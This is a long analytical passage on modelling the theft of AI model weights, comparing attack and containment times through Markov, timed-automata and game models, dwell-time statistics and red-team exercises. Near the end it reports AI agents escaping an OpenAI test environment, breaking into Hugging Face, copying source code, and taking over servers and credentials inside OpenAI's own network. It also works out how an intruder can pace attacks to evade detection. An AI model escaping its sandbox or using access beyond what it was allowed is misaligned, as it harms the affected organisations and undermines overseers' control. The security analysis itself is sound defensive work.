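It is 47% with r at 90%, 62% with r at 50%, and 89% with r at 10%. A drill that measures only how fast a team cuts off an intruder's current access would not reveal this difference, because it doesn't show whether the intruder can come back.

By choosing a modelling method, an analyst can decide without noticing whether the attacker can lose completed steps. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* reports that the developers of BDMPs acknowledge trouble with loops, which occur when a thief returns to an earlier step. The BDMP shortcut for leaving out irrelevant sequences also requires completed steps to stay completed. BDMPs are therefore a poor fit for modelling a defender who undoes a step by changing stolen passwords. In the model by Outkin and colleagues, by contrast, a detected attacker goes back to the first step or another earlier one. The survey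 also describes attack-response trees, in which a successful response resets everything below it in the tree, so the attacker can lose several steps at once.

Sending an attacker back may still be worthwhile if something else can end the attack in the meantime. Suppose a separate team is added to Jhawar and colleagues' example, and it permanently removes the attacker at a constant rate, after 5 time units on average. Without other defences, he succeeds 70% of the time. Changes to the network lower his success rate to 64%, because each repeated scan gives the team more time to find him.

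Responding also has costs, and Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, weighs these against the harm from successful attacks. In his model, defensive responses stop an attack only some of the time, and after a successful attack the defender can try to restore the system. He finds that even a defender with perfect detectors may do better in the long run by not responding during attacks, if constant countermeasures cost more than occasional failures. This argument applies poorly to weight theft, because a developer can't undo the copying of its weights the way a website's owner can restore a disabled site from a backup.

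### When the times are not exponential

Exponential times can also hide an assumption about how much progress the thief loses when the defender sends him back to an earlier step. Suppose he needs 6 hours on average to gain access, and sending out the weights then takes exactly 24 hours. While he is sending, the defender cuts him off at a constant rate, an average of once every 12 hours of sending, and each time he has to gain access again.

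If the attacker can resume the transfer where it stopped, he needs 24 hours of sending in total. The defender interrupts him twice on average, each interruption delays him by 6 hours, and the theft takes 42 hours on average. If he has to resend the whole file after every interruption, he needs 24 hours without one. Each attempt has only a 14% chance of lasting that long, and the theft takes 121 hours on average.

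A model with an exponential transfer time that averages 24 hours also gives 42 hours. The thief loses no time when this model appears to restart his transfer, because the expected time remaining in an exponential wait does not depend on how long he has already waited. For weights, 42 hours is probably the more realistic figure, since a thief keeps the parts of the file he has already received. Modelling a defence that does force him to start over would require a different distribution.

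One solution is to divide a step into several exponential parts. Jhawar and colleagues model password guessing this way, as two exponential steps in a row. The total time then follows an Erlang distribution, which varies less than a single exponential time. If the 24-hour transfer consists of ten parts averaging 2.4 hours each, and an interruption sends the thief back to the first part, he completes it without interruption 16% of the time. This is close to the 14% for a fixed transfer time and well below the 33% for a single exponential step. The drawback is a larger model, with ten states instead of one.

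Timed automata can represent fixed times directly. *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (Arcile and André, 2022) describes them as diagrams of states and transitions with clocks added. A transition can have a condition, such as a clock reaching 24 hours, and can reset clocks to zero. One automaton could represent the thief and another the defender, both running at the same time. A rule such as "analysts work from 9 to 5" is easy to include.

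An ordinary timed automaton can't pause a clock while the thief regains access, because all its clocks run at the same speed. The modeller could let the thief resume a transfer by counting the parts he has already sent. UPPAAL, the program that Arcile and André found most often in security studies, allows such counters.

Stochastic versions add random choices and waiting times. A computer can then simulate the theft many times. In each run, it draws the waiting times, moves the clocks forward to the next event and applies the consequences, until the thief finishes or the defender removes him. The share of runs that end in theft is an estimate of the theft probability. UPPAAL-SMC, an extension of UPPAAL, uses this approach to check, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a statement about a model is true. Simulation can handle fixed response times, work shifts and heavy-tailed waiting times,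 as long as the modeller can describe them.

In *From attack trees to timed stochastic games*, Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues point out that most models for choosing responses to an intrusion do not explicitly model time, although attacks and defences both take time. As their title suggests, they turn the tree into a game in which the attacker and defender can choose their actions instead of following fixed rates.

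Simulation works best when thefts are fairly common. If the true theft probability is 41%, then 10,000 runs give an estimate with a standard error of half a percentage point. If it is one in 10,000, the same number of runs produces one theft on average, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. The modeller would need about a million runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true probability. Bouissou and colleagues list rare events as a weakness of simulation for this reason, and a well-protected developer would want theft to be rare.

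## Game models in which each side chooses its timing

In the models so far, the analyst sets how fast the thief works and how closely the defender watches. But a thief who knows he must finish before he is stopped can change his pace. Kreidl notes that a skilled attacker may delay his activity when he expects monitoring to be most intense. The defender can then change its monitoring in reply. Game theory studies situations like this, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

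Working faster shortens the theft but produces more activity for defenders to detect. The running example has four stages of 6 hours and a mean containment time of 24 hours. If s is the thief's pace, each stage takes 6/s hours on average. Suppose the hazard of containment has two parts. Routine searches would find even an idle intruder, at a rate of 1/120 per hour. The thief's own activity adds s²/30 per hour, because hurried work causes more traffic and more mistakes. At the original pace, s = 1, they add up to 1/24 per hour, as before.

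Each stage contributes a factor of 1/(1 + μm), where μ is the containment hazard and m is the mean length of the stage. Here

μm = (1/120 + s²/30) × 6/s = 1/(20s) + s/5

The first term falls as the thief speeds up, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at s = 0.5, so he does best at half his original pace.

| Pace | Mean length of a stage | Mean containment time | Theft probability |
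|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 3 hours | 7 hours | 24% |
| Original | 6 hours | 24 hours | 41% |
| Half | 12 hours | 60 hours | 48% |
| A quarter | 24 hours | 96 hours | 41% |
| A tenth | 60 hours | 115 hours | 19% |

The thief's best pace depends on how steeply the hazard rises with it. If the hazard came only from his activity and were proportional to his pace, the pace would make no difference, because working twice as fast would halve the length of a stage and double the risk per hour. Detection would then work like a step alarm. If the hazard rose less than proportionally, he should go as fast as he can. With the squared term alone, and no routine searches to make going slowly risky, he should go as slowly as he can, and his chance of success would approach 100%.

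A thief who adapts also reduces the benefit of any improvement in the defence. Suppose the developer makes its sensors ten times as sensitive. If the thief stayed at half the original pace, his chance of success would fall from 48% to 5%. If he slowed to about a sixth of the original pace, it would fall only to 14%. A developer that tested the new sensors against hackers working at the old pace would therefore overestimate the improvement. These hazards are invented, though, and a real thief would have to guess how sensitive the sensors are.

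### Attacks and checks on a schedule

Farhang and Grossklags let both sides choose how often to act. Their model belongs to a family that began with FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for a resource. Either can spend points to take control of it, but neither can see who currently controls it.

In this version, the attacker attacks every t_A hours and the defender checks the system every t_D hours. An attack takes p hours, the protection time. If the attacker has control when a check begins, the defender needs d hours to discover this and another r hours to restore a safe state. d is therefore shorter than D, which also includes the time before the check. The values of p, d and r are fixed, and neither side knows where the other is in its cycle. Each player's score is the share of time it controls the system, minus the cost of its moves.

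Their first case covers frequent checks, where t_D is at most t_A − p − d − r. The attacker gains control p hours after launching his attack. The next check comes t_D/2 hours later on average, and the defender then needs d + r hours to take the system back. In each interval of t_A hours, the attacker is in control for t_D/2 + d + r hours, so the defender's share is

(t_A − t_D/2 − d − r) / t_A

The share of time the defender is in control does not depend on the protection time p. Suppose attacks come every 200 hours and checks every 40, with p at 10 hours, d at 4 and r at 6. The attacker is in control for 30 of every 200 hours, so the defender is in control 85% of the time. Doubling the protection time to 20 hours does not change this. Cutting the reaction time from 6 hours to 2 raises the defender's share to 87%, and checking twice as often instead raises it to 90%.

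This surprising result comes from two assumptions. The first is that the defender can't detect an attack in progress, which Farhang and Grossklags call pessimistic. A check during the p hours finds nothing, so a longer attack gives the defender no extra chance to stop it and only postpones the period in which the attacker has control. The second is that the attacker launches an attack every 200 hours, however long each one takes. If he waited a fixed time after losing control, longer attacks would also come less often, and the defender's share would rise with p.

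If checks are rare, with t_D at least t_A + p + d + r, the result is reversed. After the defender restores the system, the next attack begins t_A/2 hours later on average and takes p hours. The attacker then keeps control until the defender's next check and reset. The defender's share is

(t_A/2 + p) / t_D

and now d and r have dropped out. With attacks every 50 hours and checks every 200, a protection time of 10 hours gives the defender 17.5%, and 20 hours gives him 22.5%. Faster detection and reaction would only start his period of control earlier, and the next attack would end it earlier too. Between these two extremes, all three times matter.

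The defender also has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. If each check is as burdensome to the defender as c hours without control, the best interval between checks in the first case is √(2c × t_A), which again doesn't depend on p, d or r. When c is 4, this gives the 40-hour interval in the example.

Farhang and Grossklags also calculate an equilibrium, a pair of schedules in which neither side gains by changing its own. With p = 3, d = 10 and r = 1, the attacker attacks every 14.9 time units and the defender checks every 28.9. But by their own formulas, the defender is in control 36% of the time, while his checks cost as much as control for 52% of the time is worth, so he would do better never to check. The example is therefore not an equilibrium, although the error doesn't affect the formulas for the two cases above.

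### Detection that sends the attacker back to the start

Outkin and colleagues drop the assumption that the defender can't see an attack in progress. In their model, GPLADD, each step takes the attacker a random amount of time, and the defender may detect him during any step. Detection immediately sends him back, and in their power grid example he always returns to the first step.

Besides the version with hourly probabilities, Outkin and colleagues built one from MITRE's product tests. They matched each step of their scenario to a step in MITRE's test plan. Each MITRE step consisted of several tests, each of a single technique. For the whole step, they used the share of companies that detected the most widely detected technique.

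The analysis covers three defenders. The weakest acts only on traces that someone has already identified as malicious. The second also acts on alerts about specific suspicious behaviour, and the third also acts on vague alerts that take more expertise to interpret. In one variant of the attack, the attacker reached his goal without interruption about 80% of the time against the first defender, 10% against the second and 6% against the third.

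These figures treat the share of products that detect a step as one defender's chance of detecting it. But a developer may have only one of the products, and a product that misses one step may be likely to miss others. For the third defender, the step most likely to be detected before the goal has a 75% detection probability. If the products that missed this step also missed all the others, the attacker would get through undetected in 25% of cases instead of 6%.

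To compare investments, Outkin and colleagues calculate how much of the time the attacker spends in a "Ready" state, in which he has reached his target but not yet acted. In their hourly version, extra detection reduces this time most when it is added in the Ready state. With their probabilities, the attacker is in that state about 17% of the time in the long run. Raising the hourly chance of detection there from 5% to 10% would cut this to 9%. Adding the same five percentage points at the step where he moves to an engineer's workstation would cut it only to 16%.

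The difference arises because the attacker passes through most steps in an hour or two but stays Ready for 20 hours on average, so a detector there gets many chances to catch him. Outkin and colleagues warn that if detection in the Ready state fails, the defender has no further opportunity to stop the attack. They also find that making one step very difficult does little, since nothing slows the attacker after he passes it. The product data are consistent with this. The third defender has a 67% chance of detecting a Ready attacker in one variant and 42% in the other, but the attacker reaches Ready undetected 20% of the time in the first variant and 6% in the second.

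### When a response costs more than it saves

GPLADD's defender acts on every detection, but disconnecting servers and cancelling passwords interrupts people's work. In a 2010 analysis, Kreidl examines when acting is worth that interruption. He reports that a journal rejected the analysis because reviewers found the model too simple.

Time in the model passes in steps, which could be days. The system is either normal, under attack or compromised, and the defender always knows which. During an attack, the defender can wait and reset the system only if the attack succeeds, use a countermeasure that sometimes stops the attack, or reset the system immediately.

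Suppose an attack begins with a probability of 10% per day, and then has a 10% chance of succeeding each day. A day under attack costs 0.5 units and a reset costs 10. The countermeasure costs 5 units a day and has a 50% chance of stopping the attack each day. If a reset always restores the system, Kreidl's formulas give these average costs:

| Policy during an attack | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Wait, and reset after a successful attack | 0.71 |
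| Use the countermeasure | 0.88 |
| Reset immediately | 0.91 |

Waiting is the defender's cheapest option, even with perfect information. A reset costs the same before or after a successful attack, but a defender who waits needs one every 21 days instead of every 11. The countermeasure avoids a reset in 91% of attacks, but it costs an average of 9.1 units per attack, almost as much as the reset.

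### Games that end when the attacker reaches his goal

A late response may also fail. Caiazzi and colleagues give every action in their game a duration and track how far each side has got, and the side that is behind moves next. In their example, an attacker wants to send data out of a small network with a web server and a database, and most of his actions take two seconds.

In an example by Caiazzi and colleagues, the defender wins if he needs one second to switch off a proxy server that one of the attack routes depends on, but loses if he needs four seconds, with everything else unchanged. When the model leaves out durations, the defender also wins, and at a lower cost, so an analyst who ignored time would miss the danger. The order of responses matters too. A defender who always chooses the cheapest response updates the web server and loses, because the attacker uses the other route. The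 times and costs are illustrative, and the model treats every duration as fixed and known.

A stealthy intruder and the defender know much less about each other. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) considers a defender who doesn't know where the intruder is and places a limited number of detectors. The defender returns to the network at exponentially distributed intervals, and the intruder advances in between. The intruder's chance of completing all his steps before the defender returns follows the product formula, so it is again 41% for four 6-hour steps and a mean interval of 24 hours.

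Random intervals between checks protect the developer if a thief learns the schedule. Suppose a theft takes exactly 30 hours and any check ends it at once. With a check every 40 hours, a thief who starts at a random moment succeeds 25% of the time, but one who knows the schedule starts just after a check and always succeeds. If the intervals are instead exponentially distributed with an average of 40 hours, both thieves succeed 47% of the time. Regular checks are better only as long as the developer keeps the schedule secret.

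Hiding the detectors' positions also helps the defender. In a small example, Kouam and Rass give the intruder two short routes, each with an 80% chance of reaching the target in time, and a long one with a 35% chance. The defender can guard one of four machines along these routes. An intruder who knows which one takes an unguarded short route, and his chance stays at 80%. If he doesn't know, his chance averages 60% over the four possible positions. The defender could lower it to 40% by tossing a coin to decide which short route to guard, but Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements because they think random ones are often hard to implement.

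### A copied file can't be won back

The last two games suit theft because they end when the attacker reaches his goal. In the others, the defender can recover, which a developer can't do once a thief has copied the weights.

In the example with 85% control, every attack runs to completion. If an attack includes sending out the weights, the thief has them after his first attempt, and the defender's 85% control does very little to protect them. Checking more often wouldn't prevent this, because the defender in this model can't detect an attack before it is complete.

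If a check can also catch an attack in progress, the protection time matters again. The first check comes at a random moment within t_D hours of the start, and containment follows d + r hours later. For values of p between d + r and t_D + d + r,

P(theft) = 1 − (p − d − r) / t_D

If checks happen every 40 hours and detection plus reaction (d + r) takes 10 hours, a 10-hour theft always succeeds and a 20-hour theft succeeds 75% of the time. Doubling protection time from 10 to 20 hours, which changed nothing in the original game, therefore prevents a quarter of thefts here. Adding an hour of protection time helps exactly as much as cutting an hour from detection or reaction. It is still good advice to check often and react fast, but the advice to ignore protection time no longer holds.

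GPLADD's score has a similar problem. According to the same hourly probabilities, an attacker who is Ready only 17% of the time still first reaches that state after about 100 hours on average. If he could copy what he wanted immediately, better detection in the Ready state would come too late. For weights, though, being Ready only means that the transfer can begin. If the transfer takes 12 hours, he completes his first theft after about 200 hours on average. Raising the hourly chance of detection during the transfer from 5% to 10% extends this to about 380 hours, while the same improvement at the workstation step extends it only to about 213. The case for watching the last stage therefore depends on the transfer being long, and it weakens if the thief can compress the file or find a faster connection.

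Kreidl's result depends on a reset undoing the harm. In the example, resetting immediately becomes the lowest-cost policy if each successful attack also does lasting damage worth more than 4.1 units, which is less than half the cost of a reset. He reaches the same conclusion for catastrophic failures from which a reset may not recover the system. Weight theft is such a failure, so a developer with perfect detectors should respond at once unless the response costs more than the theft.

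Real detectors raise false alarms, so the cost of responding matters again. In the operations centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. At that rate, a developer that cut off the affected account at every alert would respond about 10,000 times for each real attack. Even if every real attack would otherwise have succeeded, the policy would save money only if a theft cost more than those 10,000 responses combined. If a theft cost $78 million, the reported price of training GPT-4, each response could cost at most $7,800.

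## What controlled tests and incident records measure

Most time values in the models so far are invented or based on expert opinion. Measured times come from controlled tests, in which someone attacks a network with permission, and from incident records, in which investigators reconstruct what a real intruder did. The models need distributions for the attack time A and the containment time C, but most published figures cover only part of one of these times.

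### Attack times without a defender

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how long models take to break into simulated company networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it describes how two OpenAI models took over its hardest network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a weakness for them to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

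| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded twelve times in a row, though its true success rate could still be below 100%. A model with a true rate below about 78% would do this less than 5% of the time. The median time for GPT-6 Astra excludes any unfinished runs. If some of those runs stopped because they were slow, the true median is longer.

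Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, so there is no detection or response time to compare with the 15.4 hours. A setup error also gave the models a head start, which probably makes the measured attack times too short. The AI Security Institute's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that attacks on its simulated networks begin once the attacker has access to the network, and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. If Zero Energy worked the same way, the times leave out the entry stage, and the models had no reason to avoid detection. A thief who tried to avoid detection might need longer.

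Even so, we can estimate how the difference in speed would affect an attacker's chances. Suppose the defender contains intruders at a constant rate, after 24 hours on average, as in the running example. An attack of 42.6 hours would then succeed 17% of the time, and one of 15.4 hours would succeed 53% of the time. The newer model would roughly triple the attacker's chances without being any better at avoiding detection. An attacker who wanted model weights would also have to send out the file, which takes 48 minutes in Brown and colleagues' example of a fast connection.

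He could also launch twelve attacks at once, for about $600 at $50 each, and stop when the first one succeeds. If the fastest again took 5.3 hours and the containment rate stayed the same, he would succeed 80% of the time. But if every attack added the same risk of detection, the containment rate would be twelve times as high, and he would succeed only 7% of the time. The attacker's best strategy therefore depends on how much each run adds to the risk of detection, which a test without defenders can't measure.

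Few human times are available to compare with these. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32 steps in The Last Ones, an easier simulated network with about 20 machines. This estimate is not based on a timed attempt.

### Exercises against live defenders

An exercise with real defenders could time both the attackers and the defenders. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of an exercise at two organisations, a government services body and a water company. Its red team, a group that attacks organisations with their permission, used the same methods against both at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how differently the two security teams reacted.

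At the water company, staff investigated a medium-severity alert about a program that the red team had tricked employees into running. They disconnected the three affected workstations from the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. According to Cyber Security News, these times are measured from when the program started, so they include detection and response.

At the government services body, the security team also received alerts but acted on none of them. The real alerts were hidden among thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe. The red team reached the most sensitive systems and read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards.

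The same attackers, using the same methods, thus faced one defender who needed minutes and another who would never have responded. Two organisations are far too few to estimate how common each kind of defender is, but they show that a developer can't safely assume its containment time would match another organisation's, even if both face the same attackers.

After the water company's quick reaction, the red team continued the exercise from a starting position inside the network, as if it had found another way in, and gained control of the company's Windows network. A real intruder would first have had to get back in, so this doesn't show that the defenders would have failed to stop a real attack in time. IntelFusions reports containment times but doesn't say how long the red team's progress took. The Zero Energy results do include attack times, but not containment times.

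CISA has also run exercises, called SILENTSHIELD assessments, to measure potential dwell time, or how long intruders can stay. Its red team gives the defenders no notice and imitates a foreign government's hackers over a long period. The red team knows exactly when it got in, which investigators of real incidents often don't. It also knows about intrusions that the defenders never detect, which those investigators always miss. But if the defenders haven't noticed anything when an exercise ends, the detection time is known only to be longer than the exercise.

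### Dwell time and breakout time

The best-known figures on real intrusions come from companies that investigate them. Google's Mandiant publishes statistics on dwell time, which is how long an intruder was present before being discovered. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got jobs at the affected organisations.

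Dwell time is close to the detection time D, but it doesn't include the response, so the containment time is longer. The espionage figure is long enough to make even very slow theft plausible. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, a thief who hides uncompressed weights in a model's ordinary answers needs about 118 days. More than half of the spies in Mandiant's sample stayed undiscovered for longer than that.

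CrowdStrike, a US security company, measures attackers' breakout time, which is the time between an intruder's entry and their move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. It calls the average a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the attacker began removing data within four minutes of entry.

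Subtracting CrowdStrike's 29-minute average from Mandiant's 14-day median doesn't show how much time intruders have to spare. The two companies investigate different intrusions, and CrowdStrike's average covers only criminals, while Mandiant's median also covers spies. CrowdStrike's interval ends when an intruder reaches a second machine, though he may still be far from the weights. Mandiant's ends when the defender discovers the intruder, but the defender still has to shut him out.

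The subtraction would fail even if both figures came from the same intrusions. Suppose three thieves need 1, 10 and 30 days, and their victims detect them after 5, 12 and 8 days respectively. Two of the three thieves finish before they are detected, even though the median detection time (8 days) is shorter than the median attack time (10 days).

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand over to a second group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time from entry to hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Defenders who relied on that gap have lost nearly all of it. A group that carries out the whole theft itself has no hand-off, so the change doesn't affect its attack time.

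The mean time to exploit a software flaw was minus 7 days, so on average attackers began using flaws a week before a patch came out. This figure measures attackers' speed against that of the software's maker, not the defender of a particular network, and it concerns preparation, which doesn't count towards A.

### Intrusions missing from the averages

Mandiant's figures include only intrusions that someone discovers and Mandiant investigates. They leave out the defenders' best and worst results. Suppose an organisation faces 100 intrusions. Its own software stops 60 within an hour, outside investigators examine 30 that lasted a median of 14 days, and nobody notices the other 10. The investigators would report a median of 14 days, although the median for all 100 is less than an hour. The 10 unnoticed intrusions, which the investigators also miss, set the minimum probability of theft.

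Dwell time can also change without any change in detection. In 2025, organisations first detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, someone else told them, such as the police, a business partner or the intruder. A ransomware group has to announce itself to collect a ransom. If it prepares for ten days before sending its demand, the dwell time is ten days, even if the defender would never have noticed anything. If the group cuts its preparation to five days, the dwell time falls to five days and the defender appears to have improved.

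In such cases, dwell time measures the attack time rather than how well the defender detects intruders. Someone who steals weights to use them in secret has no reason to announce himself, so the 122-day figure for espionage is probably a better guide to such thefts than the overall median, although it covers only spies who were caught.

Very long intrusions are also hard to measure, because the evidence of how they began may no longer exist. Kutscher mentions intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that hides on network equipment, to stay for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If an investigator treats the oldest surviving trace as the start, a 400-day intrusion may enter the statistics as a 90-day one.

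CrowdStrike's average has a gap as well. An intruder whom the defender stops on the first machine has no breakout time, so the average includes only intruders who got through. In the running example, each stage would take 6 hours on average if nobody interfered, and containment takes 24. Slow attempts are more likely to end in containment, so the stages that thieves do complete take an average of only

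1 / (1/6 + 1/24) = 4.8 hours

If the defender cut the mean containment time to 2 hours, this average would fall to 1.5 hours, even though the thieves were working no faster. CrowdStrike links the drop from 48 to 29 minutes to attackers' use of AI, which may well be the main cause. But the average would also fall if defenders stopped more of the slow intruders.

### Five exact theft times

Farhang and Grossklags had even less data when they looked for measured times in 2017. They used the VERIS database, which then held 5,856 incidents, 1,795 of them involving hacking or malware. Among the 150 with an exact discovery time, defenders discovered 72% in less than the average of 198 days, and one six-year case added about 15 days to that average.

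Only five incidents had an exact time until data left the organisation:

| Start of the incident | First data taken after | Discovery after |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 2 days | "Days", no number given |
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

In all four cases with two exact times, the attacker took data before anyone discovered the attack. Farhang and Grossklags conclude, as a "very preliminary first approximation", that theft takes less time than discovery.

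The sample makes this result hard to avoid, because an incident has a theft time only if a theft took place. The table therefore leaves out cases in which the defender prevented the theft, such as one where the defender discovered an intruder after two days and shut him out before he took anything.

The times also run only until the first data leaves. This is reasonable for customer records, where losing even a small part can do harm, but sending out a whole file of weights would take longer.

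Containment times were more common, with 59 exact values, but it isn't always clear what they measure. The database defines containment time, like C, as starting when the intrusion starts. But the April 2015 incident has a containment time of 15 days, even though it took a year to discover. Whoever entered it presumably counted from discovery, which would make it a response time. Taking all the entries at face value would therefore mix C with R.

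### What a list of winners can't show

Even a perfect list of intrusions, recording whether theft or containment came first and when, couldn't show a developer whether quick thieves are also harder to detect. The list would contain only the time of the first event, so if a thief succeeded after three days, nobody would know when the defender would have contained him. In *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (1975), the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that for any two times that depend on each other, there are two independent times that would produce exactly the same list.

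This matters as soon as the developer wants to predict the effect of a change. Suppose containment always takes either 2 or 4 days, and 100 intrusions end as follows:

- 20 thieves finish after 1 day.
- The defender contains 40 after 2 days.
- 20 thieves finish after 3 days.
- The defender contains the last 20 after 4 days.

In 40 cases, the thieves steal the weights before the defender contains them. The developer is considering a measure that would add two days to every theft. Thieves who took 3 days would then need 5, so the defender would contain them on day 4. Thieves who took 1 day would need 3 and would still succeed if containment took 4 days, but nobody observed how long containment would have taken in their case.

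| Containment time for the 20 quickest thieves | Thefts now | Thefts after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days for all of them | 40 | 0 |
| 2 days for half, 4 days for half | 40 | 10 |
| 4 days for all of them | 40 | 20 |

All three rows fit the list equally well. The middle row follows if the two times are independent, because the defender contained half of the intrusions that were still under way on day 2. If faster thieves are also harder to detect, the last row is closer to the truth, and the measure prevents 20 thefts instead of 30. The developer couldn't determine which row is right even with records of a thousand more intrusions of the same kind. The same uncertainty applies to a measure that makes every containment two days faster, because it has exactly the same effect on whether the thief or the defender finishes first.

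Learning more requires observing both times in the same intrusion. An exercise can do this if the defenders record when they could have shut the red team out but let it continue to its goal. The red team can also stay in place after finishing, to see when the defenders notice it. CISA's exercise at the water company came close, since the red team continued after the defenders caught it. But it continued from a new starting position, so the original attack has no finishing time.

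### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The published times can be incomplete even after a thorough investigation, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents, programs in which a model acts on its own, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not trying to steal model weights, but their attack went through stages similar to those of weight theft, from entry to copying out files.

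OpenAI has published a detailed timeline in its technical report on the incident. Hugging Face published its own, which skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes. Together they give these times:

| Event | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|
| First action that Hugging Face could reconstruct | 9 July, 02:28 |
| Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 |
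| Agents run their first command on a server | 11 July, 16:07 |
| Agents copy out source code | 13 July, 00:50 |
| Last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct | 13 July, 14:14 |

The attack time depends on which event starts the clock. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents used, so it may have been unable to notice the earliest ones as they happened. The agents got the source code about 44 hours after Hugging Face's server first exposed internal data, and 33 hours after the first command. On 10 July, the agents had already found leaked passwords for Hugging Face accounts and checked what they could do with them. If Hugging Face could have noticed this, the attack time was up to 63 hours.

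The defender's times are much less clear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week" and gives no time for when the company shut the agents out. The last reconstructed action came about 58 hours after the server first leaked internal data. If the actions stopped because Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, C was about 58 hours, and the agents had the source code 13 hours before containment. This is only an inference, and it can't separate D from R.

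The agents did most of this over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests the weekend slowed its response, as in Schwartau's example of a notification that took 64 hours.

On 19 July at 12:03, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network, in activity separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys and taken full control of a server. One had also created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next day. The response therefore took between 5.6 and 12.9 hours from the alert, depending on which of these actions counts as containment. The detection time is unknown because OpenAI's list of key events doesn't give a starting time for that day's activity.

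An earlier episode in the same report shows that detection time can continue after an alert. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to a server that OpenAI used to distribute software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI opened a security incident only on 5 July, after the server had stopped working, and took the server offline later that day. Counting from the administrator access, the detection time was roughly a day if it ended with the alert, or nine days if it ended when OpenAI opened the incident. The agents could use the server for most of those nine days.

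## AI developers: faster detection or harder steps

A developer can lower a thief's chance of success by finding and removing intruders sooner or by making the steps of a theft take longer. The product formula lets us compare the two.

In that formula, a stage with a mean length of m contributes a factor of 1/(1 + m/c), where c is the mean containment time, so only the ratio m/c matters. Making every stage 1% longer raises each ratio by 1%. Cutting containment time by 1% has practically the same effect, so both changes lower the theft probability equally. But a security measure usually lengthens only one stage, while faster containment counts in all of them. In the running example, with four stages of 6 hours and a containment time of 24, the difference is large:

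| Change | Theft probability |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Containment takes 12 hours | 20% |
| Every stage takes 12 hours | 20% |
| One stage takes 12 hours | 34% |
| One stage takes 60 hours | 15% |

To match the effect of halving containment time, a single stage would have to take 38 hours instead of 6.

For small changes, each 1% added to a stage's length lowers the theft probability by about r/(1 + r) percent of its value, where r is the ratio m/c for that stage. Each 1% cut from containment time lowers it by about the sum of r/(1 + r) percent over all the stages. In the running example r is 0.25, so a 1% change lowers the probability by about 0.2% of its value if it lengthens one stage and about 0.8% if it shortens containment.

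Comparing percentage changes can mislead a developer that has to plan in hours, however. In the running example, either cutting an hour from containment or adding an hour to one stage lowers the theft probability from 41.0% to about 39.6%. If containment takes 6 hours, cutting an hour from it lowers the probability from 6.3% to 4.3%, while adding an hour to one stage lowers it only to 5.8%. If containment takes 240 hours, cutting an hour has about a tenth of the effect of adding an hour to one stage. When the stages are equally long, the ratio of the first effect to the second is the mean attack time divided by the mean containment time. A slow defender therefore has to cut many hours to make a noticeable difference, although it also has more hours available to cut.

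### Where an extra hour helps most

Suppose the four stages of the theft in the first example take exponentially distributed times that average 1, 5, 2 and 12 hours. If containment time is also exponentially distributed and averages 24 hours, the thief succeeds 49% of the time. A developer who adds 12 hours to the average time of the 12-hour transfer lowers the theft probability to 37%. Adding those hours to the 1-hour entry instead lowers it to 33%.

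Adding delay to the shortest stage helps the developer most because exponential times vary in proportion to their mean. A stage that averages 24 hours sometimes takes only two, and spreading the delay over several stages makes it less likely that a thief gets through all of them quickly. This rule doesn't apply if the extra delay is fixed. A fixed delay of 12 hours multiplies the theft probability by e^(−12/24), or 0.61, wherever the developer puts it, reducing the probability to 30%.

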